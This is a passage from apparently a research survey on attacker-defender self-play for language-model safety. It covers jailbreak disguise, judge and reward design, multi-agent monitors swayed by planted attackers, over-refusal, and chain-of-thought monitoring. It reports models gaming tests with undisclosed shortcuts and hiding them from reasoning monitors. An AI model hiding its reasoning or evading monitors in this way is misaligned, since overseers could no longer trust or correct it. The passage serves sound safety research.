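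With a 25% threshold, the training mix can also mislead a defender. Suppose a phrase is twice as common in harmful prompts as in benign ones. In an equal mix, two-thirds of the prompts with that phrase are harmful, so the defender learns to refuse them. If only 1% of real prompts are harmful, about 2% of those with the phrase are harmful, which is below the threshold, so the defender should answer. La Malfa and colleagues propose an objective that avoids weighing harms against refusals. It allows no failures and, among the defenders that achieve this, selects the one that does most for the worst-served benign user. The threshold is then zero, and the model would refuse the phone question every time.

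### Keeping disguise from becoming a clue

A defender will use any difference between harmful and benign prompts, even an accidental one. If the attacker disguised only harmful seeds, the defender could refuse everything that looked disguised. Liu and colleagues prevent this by using equal numbers of plain harmful, rewritten harmful, plain benign and rewritten benign prompts. The attacker rewrites benign seeds to look suspicious while keeping them harmless. A disguised prompt is then as likely to be benign as harmful, so the defender can't use the disguise to tell which it is.

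*MAGIC* also trained Qwen2.5-7B on plain harmful prompts, with no attacker to rewrite them. In a test of needless refusal, this model answered 99.6% of the plain benign prompts but only 49.6% of the disguised ones. It had apparently learned to treat disguise as a sign of harm. The model trained with the full method answered 94.5% of the plain prompts and 96.8% of the disguised ones. Attacks succeeded less often against the plainly trained model (12.7% compared with 19.8%), but much of that safety came from refusing benign requests.

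The way benign prompts are made can also affect what the defender learns. In the mosaic experiments, La Malfa and colleagues took malicious seeds from existing safety benchmarks and generated benign ones by filling in fixed templates. A defender could learn to recognise the templates, much as models can learn to recognise a test. This may be why, after training, Qwen refused only 0.3% of the held-out template prompts but 6.7% of the benign prompts in the WildJailbreak test.

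### Learning from attack logs

The defender can also learn about past attacks between rounds. In RvB, the game between red and blue teams described earlier, the blue team receives a log of each successful attack before it patches the system. Huang and colleagues say that the blue team has to find the underlying fault itself by probing the system, and that this forces it to write general fixes. But the log described in their appendix names the vulnerable file, quotes the faulty code and states the cause. The blue team's 90% success rate on the pharmacy program therefore measures its ability to repair faults more than its ability to diagnose them.

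The log made the repairs less destructive. Huang and colleagues compared RvB with a cooperative group of agents that had no red team to report attacks. Up to 60% of that group's patches stopped an attack only by breaking the service, for example by deleting an important file, while none of RvB's did. Such a patch is the software equivalent of refusing everything, and a defender is more likely to resort to it when it doesn't know where the danger lies. RvB also used 18% fewer tokens, because the blue team spent less effort searching. These percentages are rough because there were only ten vulnerabilities to fix.

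In a second experiment, the blue team wrote rules for a guardrail, a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. After each round, the team received the jailbreaks that had worked, added rules against them and checked the new rules on benign prompts. Over four rounds, the guardrail went from stopping 0% of harmful requests to stopping 45%, and it blocked few benign prompts. Later versions also did better against attacks from earlier rounds, so the new rules had not displaced the old ones.

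The red team still got through on 55% of requests, but a successful attack took about 11 attempts on average in the last round, up from 1.5 at the start. The guardrail judged each attempt separately, so roughly ten failures in a row did not make it more likely to block the next prompt.

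## Hiding each side's reasoning from the other

A defender that sees only prompts has to guess the attacker's goal. If the attacker is a language model, it has often written that goal in its chain of thought before the prompt. The defender may also write out its doubts and rules before it replies. The designer can show either player's reasoning to the other or keep it private.

### What the reasoning gives away

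Self-RedTeam, the self-play method of Liu and colleagues, hides each side's reasoning from the other, but the paper prints one exchange in full. The attacker first notes that its seed prompt is a harmful one about exploiting vulnerable people, and plans to add context that will get past the safeguards. It then asks the defender for a fake recruitment scheme aimed at people who have lost their jobs. In its reasoning, the defender considers whether a real recruiter would ask applicants to invest money, and concludes that the scheme is a scam.

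Here, seeing the attacker's reasoning would hardly have helped the defender, because the prompt is an open request for a phishing scheme. If the prompt had been better disguised, the first line of that reasoning would have been enough to expose it. Seeing the defender's reasoning would help an attacker who could try again, because it includes the detail that gave the scam away.

Let $\theta$ be the attacker's aim, $x$ its prompt and $c$ its reasoning. The reasoning tells the defender something new about the aim only if

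$$P(\theta \mid x, c) \ne P(\theta \mid x),$$

and it affects play only if the difference is large enough to change the reply. Suppose half of all seeds are harmful and the disguised prompts look the same whichever kind of seed they came from. The attacker wins if the defender answers a harmful prompt or refuses a benign one. A defender that sees only the prompt loses half the time. If the reasoning correctly indicates the type of seed with probability $r$, a defender that trusts it loses with probability $1-r$, or one time in five when $r$ is 0.8.

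Reasoning can also reveal a side's next moves, for instance when an attacker lists the questions it will ask over the next few turns. Seeing these moves in advance can help the other side a lot, as it did in the covering game.

Showing the attacker the defender's reasoning can affect the game only if another turn or attempt follows, because in a single exchange the attacker has already moved by the time the defender starts to reason.

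### Writing for a reader

These calculations treat the reasoning as a leak that the writer can't control. An attacker that knows the defender will read its reasoning can write the same sentence for every seed, and the defender again loses half the time. In a zero-sum game where the text is only a message, showing it never changes the game's value, because the attacker can always write something uninformative and the defender can always ignore what it reads.

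For a language model, though, the chain of thought is also where much of the work gets done. An attacker that writes filler has to choose its prompt without the benefit of reasoning. If $v$ is the attacker's gain at equilibrium and only the attacker's reasoning varies, then

$$v_{\text{none}} \le v_{\text{visible}} \le v_{\text{hidden}}.$$

The left-hand inequality holds because an attacker with visible reasoning can write filler and do as well as one that doesn't reason. The right-hand inequality holds because hiding the reasoning deprives the defender of information. Suppose an attacker succeeds 50% of the time when it reasons in private and 30% when it doesn't reason at all. With visible reasoning, it will succeed between 30% and 50% of the time, depending on how well it can reason without revealing its plan to the defender.

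Current models may be bad at hiding their reasoning from an opponent. Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025), in *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, had models play The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player says one word, and then everyone votes on who the chameleon is. A chameleon who is caught can still win by guessing the secret word. In games with four players and 16 possible words, the informed players could win 23% of the time by ignoring the secret word and always accusing whoever spoke first. This strategy catches the chameleon a quarter of the time, and the chameleon then guesses wrong 15 times in 16.

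When GPT-5 played every role, the informed players caught the chameleon in 64% of games but won none, so every chameleon they caught must have won by guessing the word. Instructions to conceal more made little difference. Adding a fixed vector to a model's internal states made it more guarded, which suggests that the model was able to conceal more but the instructions didn't get it to do so.

Playing The Chameleon is harder than hiding a plan from a defender, because the informed players also have to signal to one another. The models also had no training in the game. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning would lose reward whenever its reasoning revealed its plan, which should push it towards vague or misleading reasoning. That reasoning would then be less useful to researchers who read it to understand the attacks.

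### Self-RedTeam

Liu and colleagues use one network as both attacker and defender. Each player puts its reasoning and its answer in separate tags, and only the answer goes to the opponent and the judge. The judge, a model called WildGuard, decides whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal.

The reward has four parts:

- **Harm.** The defender gains a fixed amount for a harmless reply and loses it for a harmful one. The attacker gets the opposite.
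- **Refusal.** The defender gains for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a benign one, and loses for the reverse. Again the attacker gets the opposite.
- **Format.** Each player gains if a program can separate its reasoning from its answer, and loses otherwise.
- **Faithfulness.** The attacker gains if the judge gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the seed, and loses otherwise.

Only the first two are zero-sum. The other two are soft versions of the constraints on the players described earlier.

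Training used 26,000 seeds and took about two to four hours on four H200 GPUs. The game rewards alone made the models worse at conversation, so the full method adds supervised fine-tuning, which trains the network to imitate 30,000 examples written by the original model. That model answered each question first and then, in a new session, wrote reasoning that might have led to the answer. The network therefore learned partly from reasoning that played no role in producing the answer.

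The table gives results on disguised prompts from WildJailbreak. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful prompts that got a harmful reply, then the percentage of benign prompts that the model answered. The "abliterated" Llama is Llama with its refusals removed.

| Model | Original | Self-play, no reasoning | Self-play, hidden reasoning | Hidden reasoning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6, 99.2 | 31.6, 89.2 | 51.0, 94.8 | 53.9, 96.6 |
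| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4, 99.2 | 37.3, 95.2 | 31.8, 94.0 | 48.9, 97.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2, 99.2 | 30.8, 94.8 | 27.2, 95.5 | 37.2, 96.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 67.5, 98.4 | 2.4, 52.8 | 14.0, 85.2 | 21.4, 93.6 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, abliterated | 99.1, 99.2 | 6.2, 47.0 | 53.6, 91.8 | 24.0, 80.6 |

The full method (last column) made all five models much safer, and the four ordinary models still answered more than 93% of the benign prompts. Training against a live attacker also worked better than training the defender alone on a fixed set of prompts. On the 14B Qwen model, with fine-tuning in both cases, attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time after self-play and 50.5% after defender-only training.

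The gains were smaller against attacks spread over several turns. Success rates against the three Qwen models fell by 39% to 51% for PAIR and by 9% to 30% for the multi-turn attacker X-Teaming.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. GPT-4o classified about 250 attacks from each method, and the effective number of tactics was 4.6 for self-play and 1.9 for the attacker with a frozen opponent. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the attacks are under the original model, rose from 8.62 to 24.74. The appendix shows that the lower figure belongs to the untrained model, although the main text attributes it to the attacker with a frozen opponent. The rise therefore shows that training changed the attacks, but not that self-play changed them more than other training would have. Odd or clumsy prose would also raise perplexity.

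### What the ablation compares

Liu and colleagues credit hidden reasoning with more varied attacks and fewer needless refusals. Their most striking evidence is a rise from 52.8% to 93.6% in the share of disguised benign prompts that Llama answered.

Those two figures come from runs that differ in fine-tuning as well as reasoning. Without fine-tuning, reasoning raised the share from 52.8% to 85.2%, about four-fifths of the total gain. For the abliterated Llama, Liu and colleagues quote a rise from 47.0% to 80.6%. Reasoning alone raised that model's share to 91.8%, and adding fine-tuning lowered it to 80.6%.

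Reasoning also made both Llama models easier to attack. Out of every hundred prompts of each kind, the ordinary model answered 32 more benign ones and gave harmful replies to 12 more harmful ones, which is a good tradeoff for many uses. The abliterated model answered 45 more benign prompts and gave harmful replies to 47 more harmful ones, so it mostly refused less. The 7B and 14B Qwen models became slightly safer and stayed about as helpful. The smallest Qwen model became much easier to attack and only slightly more helpful.

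The needless refusals also occurred only on disguised prompts. On XSTest, a set of plain questions that merely sound dangerous, Llama answered 98.5% of them without reasoning and 96.7% with it.

These results don't measure the effect of hiding the reasoning, because the opponent never sees it in any run. The runs compare private reasoning with no reasoning, for both players at once. The inequality above doesn't establish the effect either, since it describes an equilibrium in which only one player's reasoning varies.

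A Self-RedTeam round consists of one prompt and one reply, so hiding the defender's reasoning from the attacker makes no difference within a round. Researchers could directly test the effect of hiding the attacker's reasoning by training one defender on prompts alone, another on prompts with the attacker's reasoning attached, and a third on prompts with unrelated text of the same length. They would then test all three on prompts alone, since real attackers don't send their reasoning.

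There is already good reason to expect the second defender to do badly. Self-RedTeam gives the attacker different instructions for harmful and benign seeds, and each set states the seed's type. An attacker with no reason to hide the type will often repeat it in its reasoning, as in the recruitment example. The defender could then get the full reward by finding the type in that reasoning, and would learn little about judging prompts.

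### When agents read one another's explanations

Magistrali and Shani (2026), in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, varied who could read whose reasoning, though in a different kind of game. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1-8B acted as security monitors and were repeatedly paired at random. In each pairing, an agent chose whether to escalate an alert for human review or dismiss it, and was told it would earn points for matching its partner. Each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some of the agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

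In the main experiment, which had three attackers, the honest agents either saw one another's one-sentence explanations or did not. The attackers gave either a fixed, expert-sounding argument for dismissing the alert or no argument. The table shows how much the honest agents' average probability of dismissing the alert changed, in percentage points, from before the attack to during it.

| | Honest explanations hidden | Honest explanations visible |
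|---|---|---|
| Attackers argue (8 runs per cell) | +21.1 | −2.1 |
| Attackers stay silent (4 runs per cell) | +7.0 | +1.3 |

When the attackers argued, dismissals rose less in all eight pairs of runs if the honest explanations were visible. But showing the explanations had also raised the dismissal rate before the attack began, from 25.5% to 42.9%. During the attack, the rate was 46.7% with explanations hidden and 40.8% with them visible, a difference of only about six points.

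A follow-up with six attackers and a different alert dealt with this problem by continuing each population both with and without attackers. Another condition replaced the honest explanations with random words of the same length. "Capture" means that five of the six remaining honest agents chose to dismiss at the end of three rounds in a row. Each row covers six runs, and runs without a capture count as 60 rounds.

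| Honest explanations | Dismissals without attackers | Dismissals with attackers | Runs captured | Average rounds to capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | 55.9% | 69.9% | 6 of 6 | 19.7 |
| Genuine | 62.0% | 64.8% | 6 of 6 | 16.5 |
| Random words | 37.1% | 51.0% | 1 of 6 | 55.5 |

Attackers had much less influence with genuine explanations than with random words, but the population started closer to capture and was captured sooner. Five of the six populations with genuine explanations were captured even without attackers. Dismissing this alert wasn't clearly wrong, so the experiment measured influence more than safety.

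The visible explanations came from fellow defenders, who had no reason to mislead, so the result applies best to a system with several monitors that can read each other's explanations. For a red-team game, it is more relevant that attackers that argued had about three times the effect of silent ones when honest explanations were hidden. These agents didn't ignore the attackers' text, though in theory a defender could do so and lose nothing by seeing it. Showing a defender the attacker's reasoning could therefore give the attacker a second place to put a persuasive message.

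The comparison used only a few runs of one small model. The attackers' argument was also scripted, so the experiment can't show what an attacker would learn to write for a reader.

### Reading an opponent's strategy

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to reading an opponent's plan. It generates new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so models can't rely on having seen them in training. Three language models wrote complete strategies for 20 of these games, and other models played against those strategies. Some players received a full description of the opponent's strategy along with the rules, while others did not.

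Players won 0.72 more chips per game on the same deals when they could read the strategy (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). For the three models that played under both conditions, the gain was 0.87 for GPT-5.4, 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B, though only GPT-5.4's was statistically significant on its own.

For five games, the researchers could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each strategy. They scored play from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

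| Player | Strategy disclosed | Strategy hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

Scores just above 1 reflect sampling error. The two stronger models exploited a disclosed strategy almost perfectly, while Llama's score was the same with or without the description. Disclosing the defender's rules to a weak attacker could therefore have no measurable effect in an evaluation, even if a stronger attacker would benefit greatly.

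These gains arose because the strategies, unlike equilibrium ones, were exploitable and the players couldn't work them out unaided. Each match was a single deal and the players had no memory of earlier ones, so they could learn little from experience. With repeated play, hiding a strategy would probably have protected its owner less.

The strategies were also fixed programs that couldn't change when someone read them, and the descriptions were accurate by construction. The result therefore applies more to an attacker who reads the defender's written rules than to one who reads a live chain of thought, which its writer might slant.

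A separate experiment supports the idea that private reasoning is valuable in itself. When Shadarevian and colleagues gave four model families a larger thinking budget, all four won 0.06 to 0.53 more chips per game. Only the largest gain was statistically significant.

### One network in both roles

Hiding the reasoning separates the two sides less when the attacker and defender are the same network. The attacker's chain of thought is never in the defender's context, but both roles use the same weights, and training updates those weights on text from both roles. Liu and colleagues chose to use one network partly because a second would double the memory needed and partly because they wanted a model to find and fix its own weaknesses.

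La Malfa and colleagues, in *The Attacker in the Mirror*, argue that sharing weights makes training less adversarial. Let $r$ be the defender's score, $x$ the prompt, $y$ the reply and $\pi_\theta$ the shared network with weights $\theta$. Reinforcement learning changes the weights in one direction to improve the replies and in another to improve the attacks:

$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad g_A = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

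A shared network takes both steps at once. With a small learning rate $\eta$, its movement in the defender's preferred direction is proportional to

$$\eta\,\big(\lVert g_D\rVert^2 + \langle g_A, g_D\rangle\big).$$

The inner product $\langle g_A, g_D\rangle$ is positive if the two steps point in broadly the same direction and negative if they conflict. Suppose the weights have only two dimensions, with $g_D = (1, 0)$ and $g_A = (-0.6, 0.8)$. The combined step is $(0.4, 0.8)$, so the attacker's update cancels 60% of the defender's. With separate weights, each player would take its full step.

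La Malfa and colleagues write the coupling slightly differently, using the gradients of the two players' complete objectives. They define one objective as the negative of the other, so those gradients would always cancel exactly. The argument works if each gradient covers only the text its own role writes, as it does here.

La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the updates conflict, so the network stagnates and does worse in both roles. Their algebra proves that the updates are coupled, but not that the coupling does harm. The inner product could be positive, for instance if learning how disguises work made the network better at both writing them and seeing through them. They also note that the network becomes less likely to send prompts it already resists, but any attacker would learn to avoid prompts that fail, whether or not it shared weights with the defender.

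Liu and colleagues found some evidence of interference. They had to normalise the training signal separately for each role before one network could learn from opposite rewards. Their Llama attacker also refused 25% of the time when asked to rewrite a prompt, while the Qwen attackers almost never did. Llama tends to refuse in general, so shared training may not be the main cause. The abliterated Llama is stronger evidence, because it started with almost no tendency to refuse harmful requests, yet its attacker refused 7% of the time during training. The defender's training seems to have affected the attacker.

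### Separate adapters

Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, the alternative from La Malfa and colleagues, freezes the original network and gives each role its own adapter, a set of added weights 1% to 3% the size of the network. Updating one adapter leaves the other unchanged, so the players can affect each other only through the prompts and replies they produce.

The researchers compared the attackers on 100 harmful requests and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each attack succeeded. The table gives success rates in percent.

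| Attacker and target | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate-adapter attacker, untrained model | 35 | 24 |
| Self-RedTeam attacker, untrained model | 18 | 9 |
| Separate-adapter attacker, Self-RedTeam defender | 17 | 18 |
| Self-RedTeam attacker, separate-adapter defender | 6 | 6 |

The attackers with their own adapters succeeded 15 to 17 percentage points more often against the same untrained model, and 11 to 12 points more often when each method's attacker faced the other's defender. The last two rows, which show this cross-play result, differ in both attacker and defender, so La Malfa and colleagues' conclusion that Self-RedTeam's defender is more permissive doesn't follow. The separate-adapter attackers were already two to three times as successful against the untrained model, which could explain most of the cross-play gap.

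Part of the advantage at 3B came from basic competence. According to GPT-5.4's analysis of the attacks, the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote advice on how to improve a prompt instead of the prompt itself. At 7B both attackers usually wrote coherent prompts, but those from the separate adapter were nearly three times as long and better disguised. The 7B attacker with its own adapter wrote a chain of thought for only 19% of its attacks, compared with 99% for Self-RedTeam's, so its greater success can't have come from better planning in a private chain of thought.

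The defenders' results were mixed. This table shows the percentage of disguised harmful WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded in La Malfa and colleagues' own tests.

| Model | Original | Self-RedTeam | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 94.9 | 88.5 | 72.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.7 | 72.6 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.5 | 66.1 | 70.6 |

Separate adapters clearly helped the smallest model but did slightly worse than Self-RedTeam on the two larger models. One 7B training run also collapsed, after which every WildJailbreak attack succeeded.

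The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of shared weights either. Self-RedTeam updates the whole network, while the alternative updates only small adapters, which may limit how much training harms other abilities. In this comparison, Self-RedTeam's 3B model lost about seven points on reasoning tests and the adapter version lost less than one. Training a single adapter in both roles would show how much of the difference comes from sharing weights.

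### Do shared weights leak strategy?

Two roles that share a network can interfere with each other's training without either being able to predict the other. The gradient argument about coupled updates therefore doesn't establish that a shared network can already predict what its attacker will do, or that hiding the reasoning is pointless.

The claim is at least possible. The network's weights determine how likely it would be, as attacker, to write a given prompt from a harmful seed or from a benign one. If both kinds of seed are equally common, a defender that could use those probabilities would calculate

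$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \frac{\pi_\theta(x \mid \text{harmful})}{\pi_\theta(x \mid \text{harmful}) + \pi_\theta(x \mid \text{benign})}.$$

Even then, the defender would learn only the attacker's strategy from the weights. The seed in this round and the plan written for it would stay private, just as knowing how often a defender covers route A doesn't reveal which route it has covered today. If the attacker disguised the seeds so well that both kinds led to the same prompts equally often, the formula would give one half, and the defender would learn nothing about which kind was used.

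At an equilibrium the leak would make no difference, because each player is already responding as well as it can to the other's strategy. It could matter more during training, because a defender might learn to recognise its own attacker's habits and look robust, then fail against unfamiliar attackers. Separate networks that train together can develop the same problem, so a test would have to compare them with shared networks. Researchers could train several pairs of each kind and measure how much better a defender does against its own attacker than against equally strong attackers from other pairs. A consistently larger gap for shared networks would be evidence of a leak.

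## What the judge is shown

The attacker and defender use what they see to choose better moves, but showing the judge more changes the payoffs, because both players' rewards depend on the judge's score. The result that a player in a zero-sum game never loses by seeing more assumes fixed payoffs, so it doesn't apply to the judge. A better-informed judge may score current replies more accurately, yet training may still produce a worse defender because the players adapt to the new scoring.

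| What the judge sees | Errors it removes | Incentive once it affects the reward |
|---|---|---|
| The final reply | Missing openly harmful text | Write replies that look safe out of context |
| The whole conversation | Misreading a reply that depends on the question, or missing harm spread over several turns | Write prompts that sway the judge as well as the defender |
| The attacker's original goal | Taking a disguised request at face value | Keep the goal's label but drop its harmful content, unless the judge also checks the prompt |
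| Either side's reasoning | Confusing a mistake with a deliberate choice | Write reasoning that looks innocent |
| The speaker's identity or role | Treating an attacker's claims as facts | Earn trust from the role instead of the text |

Many replies can't be judged without the question. "Yes, about twice that much" could be cooking advice or a dangerous dose. Showing the judge the conversation solves this, but it also exposes the judge to the attacker's words. If the judge is a language model, labelling who wrote each passage may help it give less weight to the attacker's claims about itself.

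### The attacker's original goal

In Self-RedTeam, the judge labels the rewritten prompt harmful or benign based on the prompt itself, and the defender's reward for refusing depends on that label. One of Liu and colleagues' example harmful seeds asks for a program that deletes government files. Suppose the attacker disguises this request so well that the judge labels it benign. If the harm and refusal rewards are each worth 1, the defender's total reward is as follows.

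| Defender's reply to the harmful request | Judge labels the prompt harmful | Judge labels the prompt benign |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 2 | 0 |
| Complies, and the judge sees the harm | −2 | 0 |
| Complies, and the judge misses the harm | 0 | 2 |

If the judge mistakes a harmful prompt for a benign one, a refusal scores no higher than a reply the judge labels harmful. A harmful reply that the judge labels harmless gets the highest score. If the judge were told that the seed was harmful, it would always use the first column.

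The attacker's faithfulness reward limits this problem, since the attacker loses it when the judge's label differs from the seed's. If that reward is also worth 1 and the judge sees the harm in the reply, a successful harmful request gives the attacker a total reward of 3 when the judge recognises the prompt as harmful and −1 when it doesn't. Training therefore favours disguises that fool the defender but not the judge. The best disguises, which fool both, earn less, so the defender may get little practice against them.

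The judge needs to see the prompt and reply as well as the seed, so that it can check whether the reply advances the original goal. If the attacker turns the request for a deletion program into an ordinary question about file permissions, a judge that relies only on the seed's label will penalize the defender for a helpful answer.

An attack's success is easier to check when its goal is specific. GPT-Red's goals include getting an agent to delete a directory or post a secret key to a web address, and the reward depends on whether the attack achieved its goal. Wallace and colleagues also reward the defender for finishing the user's task, so it can't earn full reward by stopping work whenever something looks suspicious.

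When the judge knows the goal and the defender doesn't, the same reply to the same prompt can get different scores. This makes the reward noisier, but the reward can also be more accurate on average. Suppose a prompt comes from a harmful seed 20% of the time, and answering is worth 1 for a benign seed and −1 for a harmful one. A judge that sees the seeds gives answering an average score of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A judge that sees only the prompt has to guess the seed, and if it is consistent, it will always give 1 or always give −1.

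### Reading reasoning and rewarding it

A defender may refuse a request because it recognised the harm or because it misread the question, and its reasoning can show which. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can catch misbehaviour far more effectively than watching only its actions and outputs. The attacker's reasoning is less useful to a judge that already has the seed.

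A developer can read a model's reasoning without using it to set the reward. Training then shapes the reasoning only indirectly, through the answers it leads to, so writing down an intention there doesn't lower the model's reward, even if the same intention would lower it in the answer.

Suppose a model gains 1 point by taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and loses 3 points if the judge detects it. The judge detects the shortcut 20% of the time from the output, and always detects it if the model's reasoning mentions it.

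| What the model does | Reward based on output | Reward based on output and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Takes no shortcut | 0 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut and discusses it | 0.4 | −2 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If the reward doesn't depend on the model's reasoning, the model gains nothing by leaving the shortcut out of it. Once the reward does depend on the reasoning, the best policy is to take the shortcut and not mention it. The penalty would stop the shortcut only if leaving it out lowered the model's reward by more than 0.4, for instance because the model couldn't plan the shortcut without writing the plan down.

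That protection may be weakening. According to The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), safety researchers say OpenAI's Astra model does less of its reasoning in visible text. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics without writing any steps.

The concern about rewarding reasoning goes back to experiments that Baker and colleagues published in March 2025. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarises them as showing that training a model directly against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to read.

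Google later produced the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

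If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. So the 61% drop seems to come mostly from the model saying less about its shortcuts rather than mentioning far fewer of them.

In a comparable run where the reward no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, which could also have happened in ordinary training. Google cites the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

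### Other accidents, and how to find them

Other developers have made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed the chain of thought (CoT) to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The error also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

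Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests a simple test in which a developer changes only the reasoning in a recorded episode and runs the reward function again. If the score changes by more than its usual random variation, the reasoning is affecting the reward. Inspecting 100 random episodes by hand would also very likely have caught an error that affected 8% of episodes, since the chance of missing every case is $0.92^{100}$, or about 1 in 4,000. It would probably have missed a separate error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one episode in 10,000.

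OpenAI found that some of its graders, the models that score training episodes, had also seen the reasoning. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's general measure of how well a monitor can read the model stayed fairly constant during that training, and the company concluded that the exposure probably did little damage.

Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees, but points out that an average score can miss a rare but important change. Suppose the model mentioned a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader marked it down only there. The model might learn to stop mentioning that desire without visibly changing the average score. This would involve only 15 episodes in a million (the review's figure is ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic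 error). The review considers this unlikely, but frontier training runs are so large that even a tiny fraction of episodes could amount to a lot of training.

Keeping reasoning out of the reward doesn't fully protect it. Anwar and colleagues cite Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that rewarding outputs alone can make reasoning less open, even on tasks outside the training set. Developers may also select for clean-looking reasoning by repeatedly discarding models whose reasoning looks bad and retraining until it looks good. This pressure is much weaker than rewarding the reasoning in every episode, but a developer that relies on a monitor should keep some of its tests out of these decisions.

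### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

It is also possible to reward reasoning without rewarding it for looking good. Anwar and colleagues reward a model when its reasoning helps predict its own output. For a prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pieces of reasoning $z_1, \dots, z_n$, each followed by an output $o_i$ of $|o_i|$ tokens. The reward for pair $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{\pi(o_i \mid x, z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\pi(o_i \mid x, z_k)},$$

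where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the output. Suppose an output has probability 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after three alternatives. The average is 0.25, and the logarithm of 0.8/0.25 is about 1.16, which the formula then divides by the output's length. Reasoning that would fit every output equally well earns nothing.

No judge approves or disapproves of the content of the reasoning, so this reward does not penalize a model for revealing a shortcut in its reasoning. The method concentrates on the least informative reasoning. It also limits how far the model can change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning, which makes a private code harder to develop.

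Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. In a control run, they rewarded longer reasoning instead.

| | Before | After | Longer reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that cheated | 86.3 | 26.6 | 64.4 |
| Programs that solved the problem | 11.2 | 48.6 | 26.5 |
| Cheating that the monitor caught | 1.4 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
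| Other programs the monitor wrongly flagged | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

The share of programs with undetected cheating fell from about 85% to about 17%. Most of this drop came from the model cheating less, since the monitor still missed nearly two thirds of the remaining cheating.

The method also helped with harmful requests, the usual material of red-team games. On HarmBench, a 7B DeepSeek model gave unsafe replies 19.0% of the time after training, down from 25.7%. A monitor that read part of the model's reasoning got better at predicting whether the reply would be safe. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe replies, rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. Anwar and colleagues do not settle whether the gains would persist with further training or if the model adapted to evade the monitor.

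### When the judge doesn't know who is speaking

A designer can also hide the speaker's role from the judge. In a prover-verifier game, a model called the prover writes a solution and a usually weaker model, the verifier, judges it. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained language models on a version with these steps:

1. The prover receives a problem and a role, helpful or sneaky, with equal probability.
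2. A helpful prover tries to write a correct and convincing solution. A sneaky one tries to write an incorrect solution that is just as convincing.
3. The verifier reads the solution without knowing the role and scores how likely it is to be correct.
4. Training rewards the verifier for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.
5. Training rewards the prover most when its solution fits its role and the verifier gives it a high score. A solution that doesn't fit the role always earns less than one that does.

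If the verifier were told the prover's role, it could do well without reading the solution. Suppose helpful and sneaky provers appear equally often, helpful ones are right 90% of the time, and sneaky ones are always wrong. Accepting every solution from a helpful prover and rejecting every one from a sneaky prover gives the right verdict 95% of the time. Without the role, a verifier that doesn't read the solution can do no better than reject everything, which is right 55% of the time. Hiding the role forces the verifier to look for errors, which gives the helpful prover a reason to write solutions that are easy to check.

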